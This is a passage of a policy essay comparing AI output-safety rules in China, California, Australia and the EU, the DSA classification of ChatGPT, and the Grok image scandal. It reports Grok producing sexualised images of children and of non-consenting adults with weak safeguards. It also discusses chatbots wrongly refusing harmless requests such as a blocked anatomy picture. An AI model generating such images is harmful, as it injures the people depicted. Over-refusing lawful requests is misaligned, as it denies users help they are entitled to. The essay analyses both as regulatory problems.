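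Another argument is that a law should cover only what companies can measure, which supports a different list from the one the EU adopted. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected to the third draft in its *EU AI Act* (2025), but from the opposite side to the rights groups. It accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to test. It considered loss of control close to science fiction, and it complained that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" meant. It also argued that small developers could not show they had done enough when scientists hadn't agreed on a test.

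Its view of biological risk is out of date. It relied on a study that found no immediate danger from the models of the time, yet by 2026 Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The complaint about manipulation is still strong. Companies already test for many of the everyday harms that the Code treats as secondary. Anthropic's published tests cover 16 policy areas, and the civil society letter points to a list of hazards that the engineering group MLCommons developed for testing models. It is easier for a provider to measure how often its chatbot mishandles a simulated suicidal user than to measure the chance of losing control of a model.

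Free expression is the best reason to leave some harms out, because covering them would push companies to wrongly refuse lawful speech. In the US, the First Amendment also limits what such a law could require. But this objection applies mainly to lawful offensive or misleading material. It has little force against a rule on child abuse images or a duty to respond properly to someone in crisis. The final Code also lists freedom of expression among the interests at risk, so a company that takes the list seriously should count excessive blocking as a harm too.

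### The case for a broad list

Most reported harms from AI are not catastrophic. The civil society letter quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which lists scams, intimate images, child abuse material, biased outputs and privacy violations as well-established harms. A law limited to incidents with more than 50 casualties would not cover most of these.

Supporters of a narrow list can answer that reported injuries are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that killed 100,000 people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, even though most decades would pass without an attack. Lawmakers also can't rely on learning from the first such attack. These are good reasons to include catastrophic harms, but they don't justify leaving out the others.

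The drafters of the Code had a better reason for leaving them out, namely that other laws already covered them. The Center for Democracy & Technology examined those laws one by one and found gaps:

- The AI Act's rules on rights apply mostly to finished systems in high-risk uses, so a general chatbot may escape them. Even in high-risk uses, the system's maker has to address only those risks that it can reduce through its own design or technical information, which leaves out flaws in the underlying model.
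- The DSA requires assessments of risks to rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act does not require any assessment of risks to fundamental rights.
- The application of privacy law to AI models was still unsettled and depended on the facts of each case.

ChatGPT's classification as a search engine has since narrowed the gap in the DSA, but most other AI services have no such status.

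Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that some harms are easiest to prevent in the training data. Outside researchers were able to find child abuse images in LAION-5B, a large collection of training images, only because it was open to inspection. Most training collections are closed, so often only the model's developer can remove harmful material from them. A business that builds a product on the model can filter its outputs, but it can't remove what the model has learned.

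Even so, a longer list in the Code would have missed many offenders. The experts who wrote its safety chapter assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. The maker of an app that undresses people in photographs would probably not be among them, because such an app can run on a far less advanced model than the leading ones. The EU's ban on these tools suits this harm better because it applies to providers whatever the size of their models. But the ban became law 16 months after the drafters had said that existing laws dealt with the problem better, and the gap remained open until then.

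A narrow list is therefore reasonable in a law on the most advanced models, if other laws cover the remaining harms for everyone else. Together, output-safety requirements should cover a broad range of harms, with a different duty for each. China's standard for generative AI names 31 risks, but a long list is little use if every item carries the same vague duty to prevent harm. Providers should have to block child abuse images before delivery, test crisis care over whole simulated conversations, and check for discrimination by comparing matched job applications. A duty to correct false claims about a person after a complaint is more realistic than a duty to prevent them all.

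The requirement should cover bad medical advice when the correct answer is well established and a mistake could seriously injure the person who asked. It should leave out lawful jokes and political opinions, even those that many people find offensive or wrong.

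## How have existing rules been written?

If different harms need different duties, lawmakers have to decide how to word each one. Existing rules offer four models: a numerical test in China, a required safety protocol in California, a binding industry standard in Australia, and an EU ban on systems that can produce certain images. The wording determines what a company has to prove to a regulator, and whether it can comply while its service still fails to protect people.

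### China's numerical test

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, is a Chinese national standard for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its drafters wrote it to support the official registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion. Several companies that offer such services, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

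Eight of the standard's 31 risks concern "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image and promoting pornography. Nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

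The section on model output safety sets one pass mark. An appendix adds two more and describes how to test for all three.

| What the tester measures | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90 per cent in each check |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent |
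| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 per cent |

The last row sets a numerical threshold for an unusual duty to answer questions. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered". None of the other three rules limits over-refusal, so a company subject to them can reduce its legal risk by refusing more questions. In China, a company that kept refusing more would eventually fail the test.

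The standard's political content makes this duty less liberal than it sounds. The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and national heroes. A frank answer to one of them could count as harming the national image, while a refusal would count towards the 5 per cent limit, so the safest course for the company is to train the model to give the official answer. Other countries could still use the two-sided test with a different list of risks and questions about medicine, law or sex education.

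A sample of 300 is too small to enforce a 5 per cent limit precisely. If a model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of all suitable questions, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300), or about 1.26 percentage points. About 95 per cent of samples will give a result within 2.5 points of the true rate, between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent. A model whose true rate is 7 per cent will pass about one time in ten, and one whose true rate is 4 per cent will fail about 15 per cent of the time. If a company tested the 7 per cent model on ten fresh samples, it would have about a two in three chance of passing at least once. With 3,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about 0.8 points.

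A provider that assesses itself can write its own questions, within rules on number and subject. Results depend heavily on which questions it chooses, as the tests of Claude models on biological sequences showed, and adding more questions wouldn't correct a biased selection. The average score can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The main set must have at least 2,000 questions, but only 20 need to be about revealing trade secrets. A model that got all 20 wrong would lose about one percentage point.

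The 90 per cent mark also applies to the model's output before any further processing, so the result does not reflect the effect of filters normally used with the model. That partly explains why the mark is so low. A regulator can learn something about the model from this test, but cannot tell how much harmful material reaches users.

In a note introducing its English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questioned how enforceable the stricter measures were, citing fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models.

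### California's required protocol

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as video-game characters that can't discuss unrelated or sensitive subjects. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a general assistant that remembers its users could fall within it even if the company markets it for office work.

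An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details online. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that they are talking to an AI;
- remind them of this at least every three hours, and suggest a break;
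- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The word "knows" weakens these protections, because an operator that never checks ages will know about fewer minors.

An inspector can easily check whether a protocol exists, and a small company can write one without running thousands of tests. But the law sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* similarly describes the duty as maintaining procedures and directing users to helplines. An earlier draft from the California Legislature would have required regular third-party audits, but the final law does not.

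From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. This number alone doesn't measure what share of users in crisis were referred. Suppose two services each report 10,000 referrals, 1,000 of them for people who were not in crisis. If the first service had 10,000 users in crisis and the second had 100,000, the first referred 90 per cent of the people who needed help and the second referred 9 per cent.

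The annual report can't resolve this, because the law limits it to "only the information listed", which excludes the number of users and any estimate of missed cases. But operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which gives the state some grounds to object to a crude keyword search. Results from simulated conversations, like those Anthropic publishes, would be more useful than a referral count, which might not change at all even if a chatbot got much better at handling crises.

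Private lawsuits are the law's strongest means of enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can seek a court order requiring the operator to change its conduct, along with legal costs and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. But they have to prove a violation as well as a harmful conversation. Proving a violation would be fairly simple if the operator had no protocol, and much harder if it had a plausible one that failed during that conversation.

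China also has newer rules for this kind of service. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued them and that they took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must assess the safety of a human-like service and file a report with the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The regulator therefore receives evidence before most people have used the service, whereas California will receive its first annual reports more than 20 months after the governor signed SB 243.

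### Australia's binding standard

Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can issue standards that bind a whole industry. Its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) covers many kinds of websites and apps, including file storage and AI generators. The standard's start date is 22 December 2024, according to a press release carried by Medianet (2024).

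The main AI duties apply to "high impact" generative services, which users can use to generate explicit pornography or content so extreme that Australia's classification system would refuse to rate it. The eSafety Commissioner's fact sheet (2024) gives pornography generators as an example, along with some apps that undress people in photographs and lack effective controls to protect children.

A service leaves the category if its controls make the risk of producing such material "immaterial". This rewards prevention, because a company with good safeguards can avoid many of the other duties. But the standard gives no figure for an immaterial risk, and the company first judges its own category. Every service, whatever its category, must tell the Commissioner about new features that could significantly increase the risk of generating high-impact material.

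A service in the category must:

- prevent outputs that contain child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material;
- regularly test its models for this risk and promptly make changes in response;
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs;
- make its outputs distinguishable from other material, for example with hidden marks;
- warn people who look for child sexual abuse images, and give links for reporting or support when users' search terms have known associations with such material.

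The standard requires a result and specific controls, but leaves the choice of technology to the company. The duty to test and adjust makes sense because classifiers in this field go out of date within a year. But the standard sets no numerical threshold for "prevent", so a company can't tell from the text how many failures the regulator would tolerate.

The same standard also contains many content moderation rules. A high-impact AI service must look for known child abuse images stored on it, remove them, and report serious threats to the police. It must close the accounts of users who repeatedly break its rules on child exploitation or pro-terror material, and stop those users from opening new ones. Services with at least a million monthly users in Australia must also invest in better detection and deterrence.

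The Commissioner can demand reports from a company to check compliance. If the company decided that a detection system was technically infeasible or impractical, the Commissioner can require it to justify that decision and describe what it did instead. This is an advantage over California's referral count because the Commissioner can examine a company's reasoning as well as its results.

The standard handles the supply chain less well. If a company can't see or control everything in a model it uses, the standard lets the company rely on other measures. But it places very few duties on businesses that supply models for other companies to build into their own services. This leaves most of the burden on deployers, which have no control over the training data.

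Australia's industry codes add duties for material that is lawful but restricted, such as pornography. Squire Patton Boggs' *Phase 2 Online Safety Codes* (2025) explains that the codes introduce these duties for eight sectors, including generative AI services, from December 2025. Providers must assess their risks and, where the codes require it, check ages and control access.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) separates output safety from moderation quite clearly. It has one set of measures for high-impact generative AI services and a second set that applies if the service also gives access to pornography or self-harm material "other than through the generation of that material". A company that runs both an image generator and a gallery of users' uploads therefore has duties for each, and lawmakers don't have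 to classify the business as one or the other.

### The EU's ban

The EU's ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent has applied since 2 December 2026, so regulators have not had time to build an enforcement record. Under the final text published by the Council of the EU, an ordinary image generator breaks the law only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that "reliably prevent" the prohibited images, and if those images are a foreseeable outcome "without requiring significant technical modification".

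Safeguards therefore protect a company, because their absence is part of the violation. The law does not treat them as a separate defence, so on an ordinary reading a regulator would have to show that they were missing or inadequate. The company still has a strong reason to keep test results, because the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the published version of the amendment, describes adequate measures as ones that "demonstrably" work.

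The article's phrase "reliably prevent" sounds stricter than the preamble's alternative, which is to "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. If a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of a million attempts, the system still produces 1,000 prohibited images. A company could reasonably argue that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood, and a victim could reasonably answer that the safeguard was unreliable. The preamble can help a court interpret the article but can't override it, so companies would be unwise to rely on the softer wording.

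Neither the ban nor its preamble explains whether removing an open-weight model's safety training by fine-tuning counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, the developer isn't responsible for what the altered copy produces. Otherwise, the developer would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and few do. The preamble does take the release method into account for correcting misuse, presumably because a developer can't recall downloaded copies.

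The ban's limits are more precise than its safeguards test. The part on intimate images made without consent covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, which leaves out cartoons and physically impossible bodies. It allows changing the background of an existing intimate picture, but not increasing the nudity. A company may offer a system designed to make sexual images of real adults if it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. A business that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited material.

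The amendment also makes it easier to check compliance. Ordinarily, a tester who tries to make a system produce child abuse images risks committing a crime. The ban exempts people who have a defence under national law, and the preamble gives legitimate safety testing as an example. Whether an outside researcher can rely on the exemption depends on the country, so the EU may get good evidence from some member states and none from others.

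EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that lawmakers rushed the ban and ignored the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. It also objected that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The complaint about procedure has some merit, since slower drafting might have reconciled the two standards for safeguards. The export gap matters more to victims, because a picture made outside the EU can reach them just as easily.

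A ban of this kind works best for outputs that have almost no legitimate use and that people can recognise on sight. It would work poorly for bad medical advice. Every general chatbot will foreseeably give some wrong answers, so the law would either forbid all such chatbots or depend entirely on the meaning of "reasonable" safeguards. A two-sided numerical test with well-chosen questions would suit medical advice better. For users in crisis, a protocol like California's is a sensible minimum, but the operator should also have to publish how well it performs in simulated conversations.

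### Complaints

The four rules also differ in whom they allow to complain, and about what.

| Rule | Who can complain to the company | Subject | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | Users and the public | Any | Provide a working channel, and follow its own rules and time limits |
| California's SB 243 | No complaint procedure | None | Nothing, though an injured person can sue |
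| Australia's 2024 standard | People in Australia who use the service or hold an account | Seriously harmful material, or a breach of the standard | Acknowledge the complaint, investigate it and report the outcome |
| The EU's ban | Unspecified | Misuse of the system | Correct the misuse |

China required AI providers to take complaints before it introduced its numerical test. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, required providers to set up complaint and reporting mechanisms, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. Under the 2025 standard, assessors check that the complaint channel works and that the company's records match its own deadlines, so a company could pass even if it set long deadlines and rejected every complaint within them.

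Australia's procedure gives the individual more rights. The company must tell the person what it found and what it plans to do, and it may skip the investigation only in limited cases, such as when a report is frivolous. If someone complains that the company has broken the standard and is unhappy with the response, the company must refer the complaint to the Commissioner. On certain high-risk services, such as pornography sites that host users' uploads, people who report harmful material can ask for a second review by a different member of staff, but the AI duties don't include that right.

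The EU's ban refers to "reported misuse" but does not specify how a company should receive reports, how quickly it should act or whether it should reply. The preamble mentions notice and action only as one possible safeguard. Separately, Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain about a suspected violation to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

In China, the colleague in the earlier example whose photograph the man altered could complain to the image service even if she had never used it. In Australia, the standard's reporting tools are for people who use the service, and its duty to prevent outputs doesn't cover sexual images of adults, so she would have to rely on other laws. In the EU, she could report the misuse and expect the company to repair its safeguards, but the ban would not entitle her to a reply.

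China's standard requires companies to announce that they will take measures such as suspension against users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material, and Australia's requires them to close some accounts permanently. Neither gives users a specific right to have the decision reviewed, although automated detection will sometimes flag the wrong person.

The medical student whose harmless request for an anatomy picture was blocked has no claim under the Californian, Australian or EU rules, because none of them requires the service to answer. In China, the student could use the complaint channel and cite the duty to answer all other questions. But the company would only have to process the complaint, and it could keep refusing the request while staying below the 5 per cent limit.

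## When does EU law treat a chatbot as a moderated service?

The DSA gives users stronger rights than any of these four rules, including written reasons and an appeal, but only against certain decisions by certain classes of service. Lawmakers defined those classes before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a service that writes its own answers doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

### The classes and their duties

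The DSA covers three kinds of *intermediary service*. A mere conduit, such as an internet access provider, transmits other people's information. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores what users provide, and an *online platform* is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public at their request, as a social network does. An *online search engine* lets people search, in principle, all websites, and "returns results in any format". Once a platform or search engine has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, the European Commission designates it as *very large*.

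A service in several classes must meet the duties of all of them. The table follows the official text published by the Council of the EU.

| Class | Main duties | What an individual gets |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediary services | Explain content moderation in the terms and enforce them fairly (Article 14); report on moderation every year, with an exception for small companies (15) | A contact point that is not fully automated (12) |
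| Hosting services | Notice and action (16); statement of reasons (17); telling the authorities about suspected threats to life (18) | A decision on a notice, and reasons for a restriction |
| Online platforms, except small companies | Internal complaints (20); outside dispute settlement (21) | A review that staff supervise, then an independent opinion |
| Very large platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce systemic risks (34 and 35); pay for yearly independent audits (37) | No individual ruling |

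A host must give a user a *statement of reasons* when it removes or demotes something the user supplied, stops payments for it, or suspends the service or the user's account because of it. In the statement, the host explains what it restricted, which law or term it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can contest the decision.

Platforms have further duties. They must give users, and anyone whose notice they rejected, at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform must reverse its original decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds. A user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, for free or for a nominal fee. That body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind either side.

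Very large services must assess at least once a year how they contribute to risks such as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and mental health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, for example by changing how a feature works.

Articles 20 and 21 apply only to "providers of online platforms", while Articles 34 and 35 apply to both very large platforms and very large search engines. A very large search engine can therefore be subject to the heaviest duties in the DSA without having to offer anyone an appeal. It must publish a summary of its terms that includes the available remedies, but this does not require it to create any.

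The risk duties could still help people whose requests a chatbot wrongly refuses. When a company assesses its risks, it has to consider effects on freedom of expression and information, the influence of its moderation systems, and differences between languages. It ought to explain results such as the gap between Copilot's refusal rates for election prompts in English and in German.

But enforcement is slow. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. Users can also complain to a national regulator, but Germany's regulator acted on only 1.3 per cent of complaints in its first year, according to PPC Land.

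### The designation of ChatGPT

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), gives the legal reasoning in two sentences. ChatGPT can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The Digital Services Act has no hybrid class, and the announcement doesn't explain what else ChatGPT is besides a search engine. On the same day, the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users can spread material to the public.

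OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature. Hajdari notes that the figure covers the six months to March 2026. It is more than three times the threshold and about a third higher than OpenAI's figure for the six months to September 2025. The only other very large search engines were Google Search, with 364 million users, and Bing, with 119 million. The Commission publishes such numbers without endorsing the companies' counting methods.

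Before its designation, ChatGPT was already subject to some of the DSA. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that both the Commission and OpenAI had treated it since 2024 as having the general duties of a search engine. The designation adds risk assessments, audits and a duty to give vetted researchers access to data. Researchers could use that access to study how often ChatGPT refuses harmless questions about health or elections, provided they can show that the work concerns a systemic risk.

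The new duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company. Hajdari gave the deadline as the end of November 2026, PPC Land as the end of December, and the Commission as January 2027. If OpenAI received its notice on the day of the announcement, the four months end on 31 December, so Hajdari's date is wrong. OpenAI therefore did not yet owe a risk assessment in early December.

The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects these assessments to be harder for AI companies than for older services. A company must repeat the assessment before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. OpenAI changes its models often, and there is little guidance on which changes count. The firm also concludes that under the DSA "reach and risk matter more than platform type". That fairly describes the risk duties, but whether a user can appeal depends entirely on the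 platform type.

Before the decision, a Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, is only partly right that the platform label would have shielded OpenAI from liability. The DSA's liability protection for hosts covers information that users provide but, according to the preamble, not information from the company itself. OpenAI could have relied on it for files that users upload, but probably not for a defamatory answer that its own model wrote. The search engine label doesn't rule out protection, because search engines can have it to the extent that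 they act as conduits, caches or hosts.

### The ordinary chat function

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 per cent of queries, so more than half of its answers may come from the model alone. Stan reads the designation as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. In its announcement, the Commission named ChatGPT as a whole but based its conclusion on web search, so the announcement doesn't settle the point.

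The Commission has separated features of a single service before. As Vermeulen and Lemoine point out, it designated Snapchat for its social network and left out its messaging. It also designated WhatsApp because of the number of people using Channels, its public broadcasting feature. If the Commission treats ChatGPT the same way, the chat function could fall outside the designation.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that Article 34 could still cover the chat function, because it requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". The European Commission also expects to be able to investigate "any related system". The argument is strong for ChatGPT, because people type into the same box whether or not it searches, and ChatGPT often decides automatically whether to search. OpenAI could hardly assess the risk that a search answer encourages self-harm without examining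 the model that writes it.

Treating a chatbot as a related system triggers only the risk duties. The chatbot does not become a hosting service or a platform, so its users gain no right to reasons or an appeal.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Companies are the first to judge which parts of a chatbot the DSA covers, and they do so in their annual reports. Anthropic and OpenAI judged this differently in their reports for 2025.

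Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the DSA, from May to December 2025. Its overview doesn't list those parts. Anthropic describes model training, human feedback and classifiers that screen prompts as "safety-by-design" protections, and presents them as additional to the content moderation in the report. It mentions them as background because they also protect people in parts of the service outside the DSA. The moderation it reports includes its automatic detection systems and the blocking of illegal web addresses by a search supplier at Anthropic's direction.

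Anthropic's division resembles the one between output safety and content moderation, but classifiers fall on both sides of it. A single classifier may stop an answer and also lead to a suspension, and Anthropic discusses classifiers both as safety by design and as a way of enforcing its usage policy. The overview does not make clear whether a blocked request counts as moderation.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the whole year and five services:

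- ChatGPT's search feature;
- ChatGPT itself;
- the catalogue of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users adapt and share;
- a forum for developers;
- Sora 1, a video generator.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT as an interface in which people submit a request or a file and receive a response, a description that does not exclude ordinary chat. OpenAI also tells users that they can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, and refers to outside dispute settlement under Article 21. A company that ran only a search engine would not have to offer either. OpenAI presumably accepts that at least one of the five services is a platform, most obviously the forum, but the letter does not specify which decisions users can challenge.

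The resulting numbers are hard to compare. OpenAI reports warnings to users under the category "suspension of the service", and counts two actions if it removes an item and also closes the account. Anthropic says the EU's reporting templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai. In its report on Bing, Microsoft interprets the DSA's definition of moderation more narrowly than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

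The DSA gives Anthropic's selective approach some support. Under its preamble, the rules apply only to those of a company's services that fall within the law, and the type of intermediary service depends on what the service does technically, case by case. OpenAI's longer list gives outsiders more to examine, but a company can report on a service without conceding that it has to.

### Is a chatbot a search engine?

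Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for the Commission's conclusion six months before the designation. The DSA's definition of a search engine allows results in any format, so a written summary can count as well as a list of links. The article also cites the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X, which put substance over form in deciding who was the service's "provider". When the article was published, no court had applied the search engine definition to generative AI.

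Lorente and Gardhouse add evidence from the AI Act. Its preamble treats a chatbot as a way of providing a search engine when the chatbot searches, in principle, all websites and combines what it finds into a single answer. Some websites block ChatGPT, but "in principle" allows for such gaps, and Google also indexes only a fraction of the web.

This reading is convincing when a chatbot searches. Lorente and Gardhouse want to extend it to answers that come from training alone. They argue that a model uses knowledge stored in its parameters much as a search engine uses its index, and that both meet the user's need for information. They think excluding the model because of its architecture would put form above substance.

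But the definition requires a search of websites, and a model that answers from its training data doesn't search any. Meeting a need for information isn't enough, since a person answering from memory does that too without searching the web. The example in the AI Act's preamble also counts against the extension, because that chatbot searches before it answers. The DSA's method of counting a search engine's users is another difficulty, because it includes only people who have seen "information indexed and presented" on the service. In an earlier post for the London School of Economics, Vermeulen and Lemoine accepted that models working from fixed data arguably fall outside the definition.

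### Does a chatbot host what users type?

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service, but its list of intermediary services contains only conduits, caches and hosts. Lorente and Gardhouse treat search engines as hosts, because they store people's queries to improve and personalise the results. If that is right, OpenAI would have to provide a notice-and-action process and statements of reasons for ChatGPT's search feature, as well as meet the risk duties. It would not have to offer appeals, because that duty applies only to platforms, which are hosts that spread users' information to the public.

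Their own footnote reveals a weakness in their argument. During negotiations on the DSA, the Council of the EU wanted search engines to have the same protection from liability as caching services, so national governments evidently did not think of search as hosting. The final text leaves the question open.

For chatbots, it helps to separate the prompt from the answer. An answer does not meet the hosting definition because the model provides it rather than the user, as Hacker and colleagues argue in a 2023 article that Lorente and Gardhouse discuss. Vermeulen and Lemoine's earlier post raised the possibility that users "provide" an answer by prompting it, but that stretches the word too far, just as it would to say that a customer who asks a pharmacist a question provides the reply.

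Hacker and colleagues also rely on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a host can lose its status if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting users' content. That point is weaker under the DSA, which makes neutrality a condition for protection from liability but not part of the definition of hosting. An AI company that is not neutral could therefore still have a host's duties while losing that protection.

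Prompts and uploaded files come much closer to the definition. Users clearly provide them, so the remaining question is whether users also ask the company to store them. Lorente and Gardhouse think users do so implicitly, because they expect to return to old conversations and continue them. They note that the DSA requires a "direct request" for publication but not for storage. Their argument works well for saved chats but less well for temporary ones, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days even though the user has chosen not to save them.

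Notice and action would rarely help in private chats, because outsiders can't see the material or give its location. Two other duties would matter more. A company that suspended someone over what they had typed would have to give them reasons. It would also have to tell the authorities promptly if it became aware of a suspected crime that threatened someone's life, such as a user's plan to kill a relative. Because people confide in chatbots, whether a prompt counts as hosted information affects their privacy as well as their right to reasons.

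### Is part of a chatbot a platform?

Custom GPTs are the strongest candidates for treatment as a moderated service. A paying user writes the instructions, can upload documents, and can list the GPT publicly for any registered user to find. The DSA treats information as public even when access requires registration, provided people are registered automatically, without anyone selecting them. Lorente and Gardhouse classify ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform on this basis.

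OpenAI's catalogue of public custom GPTs is probably a platform under the DSA, though that wouldn't make the rest of ChatGPT one. OpenAI could argue that the catalogue is exempt as a minor feature of ChatGPT. The DSA exempts a public feature from the platform rules if it is minor and, for objective technical reasons, people can't use it without the main service. The preamble gives the comments section of an online newspaper as a possible example. Custom GPTs do depend on ChatGPT's model, but the catalogue has its own leaderboard and a selection made by OpenAI, which makes it look more like an app store than a comments section.

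Shared conversations are less likely to qualify. Anyone with the link can open one, but ChatGPT had no public directory of them when Lorente and Gardhouse wrote, so the user had to pass the link on. Under the DSA, information is public only if other users can easily reach it without further action by the person who supplied it. Shared conversations would probably qualify if they were listed in a searchable gallery.

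Some chatbots may belong to none of the DSA's classes. The DSA applies only to intermediary services, and a chatbot that neither searches the web nor keeps conversations would be hard to call one. A chatbot inside a larger service can also fall outside the DSA's platform rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine gave the example of Snapchat's My AI, which people could reach only through private messaging, a part of Snapchat those rules did not cover.

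No single label works for a product with so many functions, and the preamble's case-by-case approach points towards classifying each feature separately.

| Feature | Most plausible class | Reasons for a restriction | Appeal under Articles 20 and 21 | Risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that use web search | Search engine | Disputed | No | Yes, if very large |
| Saved chats without search | Host of prompts and uploads, but not of answers | Yes, for what the user supplied | No | Perhaps, as a related system |
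| Chats that the company does not keep | Probably none | No | No | Perhaps, as a related system |
| Public custom GPTs | Probably a platform | Yes | Yes | If very large, or perhaps as a related system |
| Developer forum | Platform | Yes | Yes | Only if very large |

Even if the chatbot were classed as a platform, the medical student whose anatomy picture was blocked would not clearly have a right to appeal. Articles 17 and 20 cover restrictions a company imposes because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms. The student could argue that the prompt is such information, and that blocking it suspends the service "in part". OpenAI files warnings as suspensions, which slightly supports this argument. But the student can immediately send another prompt, so a single refusal hardly looks like a suspension. And if the model refused because of its training, the company may never have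 decided that the prompt broke a rule.

If saved chats count as hosting, a user whose account OpenAI closes over an uploaded photograph has a better claim to an explanation. A user who builds a public GPT that OpenAI then removes has the clearest right to appeal.

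## Who is responsible when one company generates an image and hosts it?

In the photograph example, one company's system made the picture and another company's network spread it. Elon Musk's companies did both in the winter of 2025–26. His AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which has its own account on his social network, X. When users used Grok to produce sexual images of real people, regulators had to decide whether the problem was an unsafe AI system, a badly moderated network or both.

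### The images and the safeguards

From late 2025, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and a short instruction to alter it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that Grok edited images to undress children, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being physically harmed. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a "deluge" of such images on X, whose targets included women as well as children.

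By the best available count, Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that then spread on X. Vergnolle takes this figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The figure excludes images of adults, so the total number of sexual images must be higher.

Grok's safeguards were weak. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. A lawsuit also accuses xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails".

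By 15 January 2026, X had told Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, that it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom welcomed this but kept investigating. The measures were evidently incomplete. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

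### What the Online Safety Act covers

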